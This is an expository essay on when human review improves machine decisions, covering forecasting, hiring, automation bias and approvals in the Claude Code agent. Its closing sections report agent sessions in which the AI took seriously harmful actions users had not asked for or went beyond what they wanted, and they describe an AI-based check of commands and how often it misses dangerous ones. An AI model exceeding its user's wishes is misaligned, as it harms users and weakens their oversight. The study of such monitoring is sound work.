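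People who received suggested answers were more likely to get a recommendation that matched the specialists' opinion. Accepting the recommendation also improved their final decisions. But everyone worked on the same case, so it is hard to tell whether the program helped people judge insolvent companies or just moved them towards closing this one. A fairer test would also include companies that ought to survive.

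Neither restricting users nor guiding them worked in one forecasting experiment. Many companies let staff adjust a computer's sales forecasts, and people often make small changes that waste time and can reduce accuracy. Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, gave people statistical forecasts for products that were sometimes on promotion. One version of the system blocked small adjustments. Another advised users to adjust the forecasts only for promotion periods. A control group could adjust them freely.

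Blocking small adjustments reduced unnecessary ones, but it also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large, so accuracy fell. Guidance led to better use of the system, but people often ignored it and, to the researchers' surprise, found it less acceptable than the restriction. This program's advice may have been less welcome than that of Parkes's program because it told people when to stop using their own judgment, while Parkes's helped beginners through a question they could not easily answer alone.

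### What-if analysis and the illusion of control

Managers were especially fond of "what-if" analysis, which meant trying one plan after another on a model or spreadsheet, as executives did when they considered an acquisition. In *Computer-Assisted Decision Making* (1994), Kottemann, Davis and Remus tested the method on a simulated production-planning task. People who had a what-if tool did no better than people without one, but believed it was significantly more effective than working unaided. They also had no preference between the tool and a simple decision rule that would have saved them a great deal of money.

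The same researchers had found earlier that the average can hide large effects in both directions. In *What-if analysis and the illusion of control* (1991), Davis, Kottemann and Remus reported that what-if analysis improved performance for about half of the people in a production-scheduling task and worsened it for the rest. All but one of them thought it had helped, and some still thought so after seeing results that showed the opposite.

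People who feel actively involved in producing an outcome tend to have an unjustifiably high expectation of success, which psychologists call the "illusion of control." A what-if tool encourages this illusion. Someone who tries six plans and keeps the best has watched the projected results improve, and may naturally credit the tool. But all six plans may be poor, and the person never sees the plan a formula would have chosen or the one they would have made without the tool.

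In *The effect of decision support systems on managerial performance and decision confidence*, participants managed a company's cash and other liquid assets for 24 periods, and half of the participants had a what-if tool. Overall, the tool made no significant difference to their results or their confidence. Among the worst performers, however, those with the tool were significantly more confident than those without it, and the same was true among the best performers. In *Active Involvement, Familiarity, Framing, and the Illusion of Control*, people who expected more success were more satisfied and less inclined to think further before deciding, but they did not make better decisions.

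Taylor found that just feeling that a tool has saved them work can make people think it is more accurate. In an experiment, 72 business students used the same decision tool, but a pop-up message encouraged some of them to think it had saved them more effort. Differences in how much effort the students thought they had saved explained 15.1% of the variation in how accurate they thought the tool was.

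A user's favorable opinion of a decision aid is poor evidence that it improves decisions. Nearly 90% of the people who answered Parkes's closing question said they would use the insolvency program at work, and Westinghouse called its acquisition models very valuable. Both may have been right, but people in the what-if experiments gave similar praise to a tool that was not helping them.

### The advertising model on trial

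John Little's "decision calculus" depended on managers' guesses. In *Judgment Based Marketing Decision Models*, Chakravarti, Mitchell and Staelin (1979) had people estimate the inputs to ADBUDG, Little's model for setting advertising budgets, and then use it. They found that people could not use experience with a narrow range of budgets to predict what would happen outside that range. In some situations, people made worse decisions with the model than without it.

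The curve in Little's model shows why. In the earlier example, a brand had a 10% market share, and its manager believed advertising could raise this to 14% at most. Suppose a second manager of the same brand thinks the maximum is 20%, and chooses the other inputs to match past sales. If the company has never varied its budget by more than 10% either way, both managers' curves can fit past sales almost perfectly, and within that range they differ by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

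But the first curve predicts a share of 12.35% for a doubled budget, and the second predicts 13.09%. Going from a 50% increase to a doubling costs $1 million. If a point of share is worth $1 million, the first manager expects to get back about $850,000 and stops at the 50% increase, while the second expects about $1.35 million and doubles the budget. They can't tell from the brand's past sales who is right, but the model will still give each of them an exact budget.

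Little and Lodish (1981) replied that many of the critics' conclusions matched their own experience, but that the experiments did not justify blaming the model. Participants had to estimate five inputs using 6 to 18 past observations of advertising and market share, with no other information about the market. A real manager would also know the customers and competitors, and could draw on several sources of data.

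This is a fair point about the experiment, but it doesn't show that managers' wider knowledge is accurate enough. Such models also sometimes do well in the laboratory. McIntyre (1982), in *An Experimental Study of the Impact of Judgment-Based Marketing Models*, tested 96 people who had to divide a budget among several markets, varying the number of markets and how unpredictable they were. A decision calculus model generally improved their decisions, especially as measured by profit.

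The best evidence in Little and Lodish's favour came from a real sales force. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Model Based Salesman's Planning System* (Fudge and Lodish, 1977) reports a 1975 test of a program called CALLPLAN on 20 United Airlines salesmen in New York and San Francisco. Each salesman and his manager estimated how much an account would buy if he visited it more or less often. The program combined these estimates with travel time, visit length and the profit on each account to find the schedule of visits that would bring in the most sales or profit in the time available.

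Local managers first sorted the salesmen into ten pairs with similar territories, revenue and personal characteristics. The researchers then picked one from each pair at random to use the program. They told the others that they were also in an experiment, and had them estimate their expected sales by hand. This was sensible, since salesmen might do better just because they were being watched or had been made to think about their accounts.

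After six months, the salesmen with CALLPLAN had sold 8.1% more on average than their counterparts. Fudge and Lodish put the probability of an increase that large occurring by chance at under 2.5%. But with only ten pairs, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Their test result implies a 95% range from slightly above zero to about 16%. Lodish had also designed CALLPLAN.

CALLPLAN probably suited its users better than ADBUDG suited the people in the laboratory. A salesman who has visited a customer for years has some idea of what one more visit a month would bring in. He can't easily work out in his head how that visit compares with every other use of his time, so the program did that for him. Little lists a second field experiment, by Edelman in 1965, that also favoured models with judgmental inputs. Little was defending his own idea, but the field results suggest that people can supply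 useful estimates about matters they know well. Chakravarti and colleagues had shown the problems that arise when people estimate beyond what they know.

### A person, a model, or both

Most of these experiments compared people with an aid to people without one. The experiments rarely measured how well the computer would have done alone, partly because many systems could not reach a decision without a person. Because AI models can make decisions by themselves, researchers now often compare a person, a model, and the two together.

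Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did about as well as someone at the 74th percentile without it. But the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Adding AI improved results when the person was better alone, but adding a person tended to lower them when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, looked more promising.

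Researchers running an old DSS experiment would have measured only the gain over people alone and called the system a success. A hospital that plans to keep its doctors in charge does need to know whether they decide better with the AI than without it, but one that is thinking of automating a decision needs to know whether doctors with the AI do better than the AI alone. They do so only if they correct more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce by overriding its right answers.

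The experiments in that review date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the AI in them was much weaker than today's. Some of the clearest trials of chatbots since then have been in medicine. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with only the usual reference sources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, however, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

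A second trial by the same group, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), had a better result. It tested 92 doctors on how to manage patients, which involves weighing risks and preferences as well as facts. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Unlike Todd and Benbasat's participants, they evidently did not use their aid to save themselves work, although some of the extra time must have gone on typing questions and reading the answers.

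How a system organises the work may explain some of the difference between trials. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT that had the clinician and the AI each make their own assessment of a case. It then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on both. In Silver's terms, this design both restricts and guides its users. Among 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85% and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either combination, so the system clearly helped the clinicians, but there was no sign that they improved on the AI's score.

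In a larger trial, AI models did not help people without medical training assess medical situations. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three AI models, and the rest used whatever source they normally would. Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Users often left out important details and did not always accept a model's correct suggestion.

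That trial also shows a problem with measuring a "model alone". The 94.9% came from models given a complete, clear account of the case written by someone else. A sick person at home has to notice the symptoms and decide which ones to mention. In the trials with doctors, too, the written cases already contained facts that a doctor normally has to get by questioning and examining the patient, so a model that did better than doctors on those cases did better at only part of their job.

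All of these medical trials used models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. If the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found holds, a stronger model makes it harder for a person to add anything when all the relevant facts are already written down. Better models may help more when facts are missing, because they can ask for them.

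## Were people right when they overruled the machine?

Field studies of forecasting, hiring and shop stock have found that people too often override a system's recommendations, either by changing them or by replacing them. Overrides helped in some cases, mostly when people knew something important that was missing from the system's data.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were arguing about this before companies had decision support systems. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting how people would behave, such as whether a parolee would reoffend. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal ... and Formal ... Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the clinical method, in which a person thinks the evidence over informally and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and the mechanical method, in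 which a fixed procedure such as an equation combines the evidence. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts.

Later research supported him, though the formulas' advantage was modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts were substantially better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, neither had a large advantage, but a formula is usually cheaper to use than an expert.

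A formula can use only the facts that people give it. In Meehl's example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the equation. This is the best argument for letting people override a system, but it works only if they can distinguish a decisive fact that the system lacks from a hunch.

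### A copy that beats the original

*Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making* (Bowman, 1963) applied a related idea to factories. Bowman fitted a production rule to managers' past decisions about output and employment, instead of working it out from the company's costs as management scientists normally did. Such a rule might set production at a fraction of expected sales, minus a fraction of existing stock, with both fractions estimated from those past decisions. He tried the method on half a dozen cases and found that such a rule could outperform the managers it copied.

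The explanation he offered, as Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, restates it, is that managers make good decisions on average but vary too much from one decision to the next. Suppose the best output for a factory is 1,000 units every month. The manager reacts to whatever happened that morning and chooses 1,120 units half the time and 920 the other half, which averages 1,020. If the cost of a mistake rises with its square, the manager's average penalty is

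(120² + 80²) / 2 = 10,400

A rule that always chooses the manager's own average of 1,020 is wrong by 20 units every month, for a penalty of only 20² = 400. In general,

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average decision and the best one, and variance measures how widely the decisions scatter around their average. Here the manager's penalty is 20² + 100², the squared bias plus the variance. The rule has the same bias but no scatter, so it does better even though it uses no information that the manager lacks.

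But the variation in the manager's choices may reflect useful information. Suppose the best output is 1,100 units in months when a large customer is about to order and 900 in other months, and the customer telephones the manager in advance. The manager makes the same choices as before, 1,120 and 920, but each is now only 20 units too high, for a penalty of 400. The rule still chooses 1,020 every month, for an average penalty of 10,400. Nobody can tell from the manager's decisions alone which situation the factory is in. To find out, researchers need to know what the system recommended, what the person did and what happened afterwards.

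### Adjusted sales forecasts

Companies often keep records of the software's sales forecast, the planner's revision and the actual sales. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a retailer and three manufacturers, one of medicines, one of food and one of household cleaning products. At each company, software forecast the sales of every product, and planners could then change the figure.

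The manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. An earlier working paper from the same project, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, compares the errors before and after these changes, as percentages of actual sales:

| Planners' change | Mean error: software | Mean error: after change | Median error: software | Median error: after change |
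|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturers, raised** | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| **Manufacturers, lowered** | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| **Retailer, raised** | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| **Retailer, lowered** | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Lowering a forecast generally made it more accurate. At the manufacturers, raising one made the mean error worse but the median error slightly better, so a minority of very bad increases must have pulled up the mean. Percentage errors exaggerate the contrast between raising and lowering. If a product sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 is 200% too high, but even a forecast of zero is only 100% too low. Still, lowering also improved the median error more than raising did, and extreme cases affect the median much less.

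Large changes to the software's forecasts were more useful than small ones. When the manufacturers' planners made a relatively small increase, sales exceeded the software's forecast only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for relatively large increases. Planners were also right about the direction of large decreases more often (79%) than small ones (63%).

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007), a plainer account of the research, suggests why. A large change that goes wrong may attract senior managers' attention, so a planner who makes one probably has a good reason, such as reliable news of an event missing from the software's data. Many small changes seemed to serve mainly to show that the planners were doing their jobs. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings tended to change more of the forecasts that came up early, then accept the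 later ones as they tired. The researchers blamed the bad increases on optimism, often encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

The manufacturers' increases and decreases together reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. The retailer's increases look terrible, but its planners were often entering a level that sales would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out. If expected sales are 500 units, 550 may be a sensible amount to stock even though it is a worse forecast. The company called both numbers "forecasts", so other managers could easily mistake one for the other.

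The retailer's software was also poor. A forecast that repeated the previous week's sales would have been more accurate on average than either the software's forecasts or the planners'. A system may be at fault when people constantly override it.

A later analysis, *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and was less favourable to the planners. Their adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. A statistical correction for bias made their final forecasts more accurate, so some of the planners' mistakes were regular enough for a formula to predict.

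### Hiring against the test

Planners learn within weeks whether a forecast was right, but recruiters rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, so it is harder for them to learn from their overrides. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had begun giving an online test to applicants for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or answering calls. The test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red, and recruiters could use the rating or ignore it.

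The companies mainly wanted people who would stay. The median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training. Because offices adopted the test at different times, the researchers could compare hires made with and without it while allowing for differences between offices and years. The test lengthened the average stay by about 25%.

The data from after testing began covered 445 recruiters and about 91,000 hires. Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a recruiter hired someone ahead of an applicant with a better colour. Suppose five greens and five yellows apply for four jobs, and the recruiter hires three greens and one yellow. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow was hired ahead of two greens. The maximum possible was 20, if the recruiter had hired four yellows ahead of all five greens, so the exception rate is 2/20, or 10%. The average rate in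 the study was 22%.

Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among recruiters in the same office with similar applicants. The test also helped less at offices that often overruled it. It lengthened stays by about 25% at an office with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% at an office one standard deviation above the average.

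The researchers had no record of job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where every green applicant turned the job down. But the result held when they looked only at groups of applicants with at least as many greens as jobs. To check whether recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the test missed, they looked at applicants whom a recruiter had passed over one month and hired in a later one. Passed-over greens stayed in the job about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than those reds. Passed-over greens also stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference was too small to be sure of. Recruiters might also have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for better workers, but the researchers found no sign of this where companies measured output per hour.

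Nobody assigned recruiters at random to follow or ignore the test, so some unmeasured difference between them could still have affected the results. The jobs were also simple and solitary, and recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A manager choosing a close colleague for complicated work may know much more that a test can't measure.

### Two experiments with spare parts

Companies can get stronger evidence by deciding at random when people may override the machine. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes such an experiment at a car parts retailer. A tool listed parts that certain stores should stop stocking, and the company's merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 parts, the company randomly chose about 15% of the stores to follow the tool and let the merchants decide for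 the rest.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides lost money on parts whose sales had levelled off or were falling, but made money on parts whose sales were still growing. This is plausibly because the tool has little sales history from which to forecast demand for a newer part, while a merchant may have heard about that demand from suppliers or customers.

A second experiment had the opposite overall result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied a spare-parts chain where merchants could change a part's sales forecast before an algorithm used it to decide on stock. Letting them do this raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the algorithm.

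Merchants in this second experiment corrected one input and left the final calculation to the machine. That may be a better division of work. A merchant may know that demand for a part is about to rise, but is less likely to beat a program at balancing extra sales against the cost of holding stock. But the two experiments involved different tools and decisions, so we can't be sure this explains why their results differed. In both, merchants helped with growing products.

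The gains came from relatively few parts. In a web appendix covering 17,476 parts, Kesavan and colleagues estimate that the 10% with the highest total margins provided about two-thirds of the overall benefit, and the top 20% provided nearly all of it. For some low-margin parts, the merchants' changes reduced profits. Yet among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of parts whether margins were high or low, so they could have saved a lot of work by leaving the less valuable ones alone.

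### When does review help?

The effect of a review depends on how often the machine is wrong as well as on how good the reviewer is. Suppose the machine gets a share e of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share c of those errors, but also spoils a share f of the answers that were right. The errors left after the review are the ones the reviewer missed plus the ones the reviewer introduced:

new error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

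This is lower than e only if

ec > (1 − e)f

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the machine's errors and spoils 3% of its right answers. If the machine makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 800 of them and spoils 240 of the 8,000 right answers, so the error rate falls from 20% to 14.4%. If the machine makes only 500 errors, the same reviewer corrects 200 but spoils 285 right answers, and the rate rises from 5% to 5.85%.

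| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% |
| 10% | 8.7% |
| 5% | 5.85% |
| 1% | 3.57% |

The break-even error rate is e = f/(c + f), about 7% here. A reviewer who was useful when a company installed its system can therefore become harmful as the system improves, without getting worse at the job. To improve on a machine with a 1% error rate, a reviewer who still caught 40% of its errors would have to spoil fewer than about one in 250 right answers. In practice, c and f will probably change too. A better machine's errors may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who trusts it may change fewer answers or check them less carefully.

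Forecasts are rarely exactly right or wrong, but a similar condition applies to them. Call the machine's error ε and the person's change η. The variance of the final error is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

People's changes add variance of their own, as in Bowman's theory, so they reduce the total variance only if they offset the machine's errors by more than they add. This happens when cov(ε, η) < −½var(η), where ε is the machine's error and η is the change. In the second spare-parts experiment, the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting errors, a net reduction of about 1,770.

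That experiment also shows that a high error rate isn't enough to make review useful, because the reviewers still have to know something that would improve the forecast. For growing products, the merchants' changes reduced the algorithm's average squared error, adjusted for the number of stores, from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, the error was about 2.25 with or without their changes. The algorithm also did badly on parts from small suppliers, but there the merchants' changes reduced the error only from 3.12 to 3.04.

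Even when overrides help, a better machine might help more. Columbia Business School describes research on a company whose sales staff could depart from its list prices. The researchers estimated that profits could have been up to 27% higher than with the staff's changes if the company had used the data behind its list prices to calculate a separate price for each market. The estimate comes from a calculation rather than a trial, but it shows why a company should ask what its staff are correcting before deciding that it will always need them to.

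### A few very expensive errors

The calculation so far treats all errors as equally costly, but some cost far more than others. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, gives examples from pricing programs. Programs that tracked competitors' prices offered a textbook for $23 million. In another case, a mistake left thousands of products priced at £0.01, and many small sellers lost up to £100,000.

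Suppose that, of the 500 errors the machine makes in 10,000 cases, 490 cost $100 each and ten cost $100,000 each. Without review, the errors cost $1,049,000. A reviewer who corrects 40% of both kinds leaves 294 of the $100 errors and six of the $100,000 errors. If the reviewer also changes 285 correct answers to wrong ones, at $100 each, the total cost is $657,900. Review has increased the number of errors from 500 to 585 but reduced their cost by more than a third.

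This depends on the reviewer's own errors being cheap. If one in 50 of them also costs $100,000, as with the machine's, the total rises to about $1.23 million and the company would have done better without the review. The general condition is

ecM > (1 − e)fR

where M is the average cost of the machine errors that the reviewer corrects, and R is the average cost of the errors that the reviewer introduces. The saving also has to cover the reviewer's wages.

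A company can make overrides more likely to be right by narrowing the reviewer's task. Someone who looks only for absurd prices will easily catch a £0.01 product and will almost never change a correct price. This works less well when a costly error looks ordinary, as in Ackoff's inventory case, where a reviewer couldn't tell from any single order that the program had placed it too early.

A company also needs good records to tell whether its reviewers are helping. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of 149 forecasters, 69% said their companies recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively.

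### Refusing good advice

Some people reject a machine's advice even after seeing that it is better than their own judgment. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. In their experiments, people chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, and earned more if the forecasts they chose were accurate. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Trusting a model less after it makes a mistake is reasonable, but these people forgave a person's mistakes more easily than a model's.

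The same researchers later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. The small adjustments that wasted the planners' time may therefore have been useful. If a company bans them, its planners may stop trusting the software or, as in the forecasting experiment that blocked small changes, make larger ones instead. Harmless adjustments can be worth allowing if they get people to accept a forecast that is mostly right.

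In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, so people don't dislike algorithms in general. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. This is awkward for companies, which usually want their most experienced people to review a system.

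Recent medical trials suggest that people also reject good advice from AI models, as some British adults did when they used one to assess medical situations. Clinicians who saw an AI's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, while the AI alone scored 90%. If those scores were shares of right answers, the clinicians must have changed almost 6% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones even if they corrected none of its mistakes, and 10% if they corrected 40% of them. The gap between the scores could be due to chance, however.

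## Did reviewers check what the machine proposed?

The planners and recruiters who overruled their systems had at least looked at what the systems proposed. Many reviewers don't look, or don't look closely enough to notice a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequately checking it against other evidence. At its worst, it leads to rubber-stamping, or approving the output without a review that could have changed the result.

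### Why reviewers stop reading

A sensible person can end up rubber-stamping a machine's proposals. Suppose an employee reviews 100 proposals a day, one in 500 is wrong, and checking each one properly takes 30 seconds. Careful checking takes 50 minutes a day and finds about one error a week. On most days, an employee who clicks "approve" without reading gets the same results and has 50 more minutes for other work.

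Finding each error takes a little over four hours of labour, or $250 at $60 an hour, so checking saves the company money if the average error costs more than that. If an error costs only $20, skimming is the right choice, and the company might as well stop requiring approval. But a manager can see at once how many proposals an employee gets through, and may not hear about a missed error for months. An employee whose manager cares about speed therefore has a reason to skim even if each error costs the company $10,000.

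After seeing hundreds of sound proposals from the machine, reviewers also reasonably expect the next one to be sound. People who expect to find no errors tend to look less carefully.

### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, while studying how people use cockpit computers. They distinguished two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

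Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment on 80 students who performed simplified flying tasks on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and some gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Over eight flights, the aid failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave wrong instructions on six others. The averages that Skitka reports work out as follows:

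| Share of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **88 events where the aid was right** | 94% | 82% |
| **6 events the aid did not announce** | 59% | 97% |
| **6 events with wrong instructions** | 35% | No instructions given |
| **All 100 events** | 89% | 84% |

The aid therefore helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 11 more of the events where it was right and about six fewer of the events where it was wrong. But if each mistake it caused did, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much harm as each mistake it prevented, the students would have done better without it. In a real cockpit, obeying a false alarm can easily do far more harm than pressing a button late.

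The students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Even so, 23% of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Those who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, though they were asked about this afterwards and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

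Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to justify doing so. They knew the right procedure but didn't follow it, so a company can't find out how well its reviewers check by asking them.

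Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. Adding a second person did not significantly reduce either kind of error, though the "co-pilots" also had arithmetic problems to solve and each partner may have relied on the other. Displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction did not help either. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those told that they must check every instruction followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those taught about automation bias followed 2.59, but this training did not reduce omission errors.

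Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested another remedy, holding people accountable, in a 1998 experiment with airline pilots. *Automation Bias* reports that imposing accountability on some of the pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Later experiments examined what reviewers had checked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, summarise two studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who followed it had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed the error. People who had never seen the aid fail during training checked less. In their own experiments,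 Manzey and colleagues found signs that some people looked at contradictory readings without taking them in. A log showing that a reviewer opened the right file is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer considered its contents.

It is less clear whether people check more carefully when a machine does less for them. In a 2001 study of pilots dealing with aircraft icing, an aid that recommended an action did more harm when it was wrong than one that only described the icing. But Manzey and colleagues compared three aids, from one that only diagnosed a fault to one that could also carry out the repair, and found automation bias with all three.

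### What users of a coding agent approve

Some of the best data on how people review AI agents comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In its original default setting, the agent asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

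A 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users weren't reading the requests, because a perfect reviewer would also have approved 97% if that share of the commands were fine. Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the requests altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for the most powerful kind of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. Many users evidently thought the requests weren't worth answering.

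Claude Code can write a plan before it starts work, and users treated these plans very differently, rejecting 39% of them. They may have read plans more carefully because a plan is easier to judge than a long series of commands. But users can also reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way, so the two rejection rates don't measure how well people spot errors. The 39% rate does show that users weren't approving plans automatically and that their reviews often changed what happened next.

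### The planted command

Measuring how well people spot errors requires knowing where the errors are, so Anthropic planted them in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

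The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. An automatic check, in which another AI model judges each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automatic check's rate stayed flat. The most obvious explanation for the testers' decline is fatigue, though it may also reflect that those who clicked through requests quickly were more likely to reach 50.

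The published totals also show how far the testers and the automatic check caught the same commands:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Automatic check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, and letting testers stop commands too would have raised the total to only 943. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked and 5% of those it missed. The 5% is based on only six commands, but it suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch. If so, the testers helped least with the commands that most needed a second opinion.

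The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, because it was replacing permission requests with the automatic check as the default on most of its subscription plans. It wrote that business customers who used the check completed about 25% more pieces of code. Even so, the gap is very large. If users working on their own projects stopped four times the share of dangerous commands that the testers did, they would still stop only 54%.

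The 89% figure is a less reliable estimate of how the check performs in ordinary use. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported a test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The post warned that for someone who carefully reviews every action, switching to the automatic check was "arguably a regression". The programmer Simon Willison accepted that asking people for constant approval doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that a check catching 89% of dangerous commands still lets through 11%.

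Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. These sessions avoid the artificiality of the experiment, but users chose which approval method to use, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

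### Watching instead of approving

Another Anthropic study is more encouraging about users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

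Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users had changed how they supervised. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is like watching stock levels instead of approving each order. That approach would have helped in Ackoff's inventory case.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* was more skeptical, saying that experienced users did not intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting partly support this doubt. Only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the same shares applied to experienced users, they supplied such information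 or corrections in about 3% of turns. Nobody planted errors in these sessions, so the study can't show how many problems users missed. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up before they became experienced.

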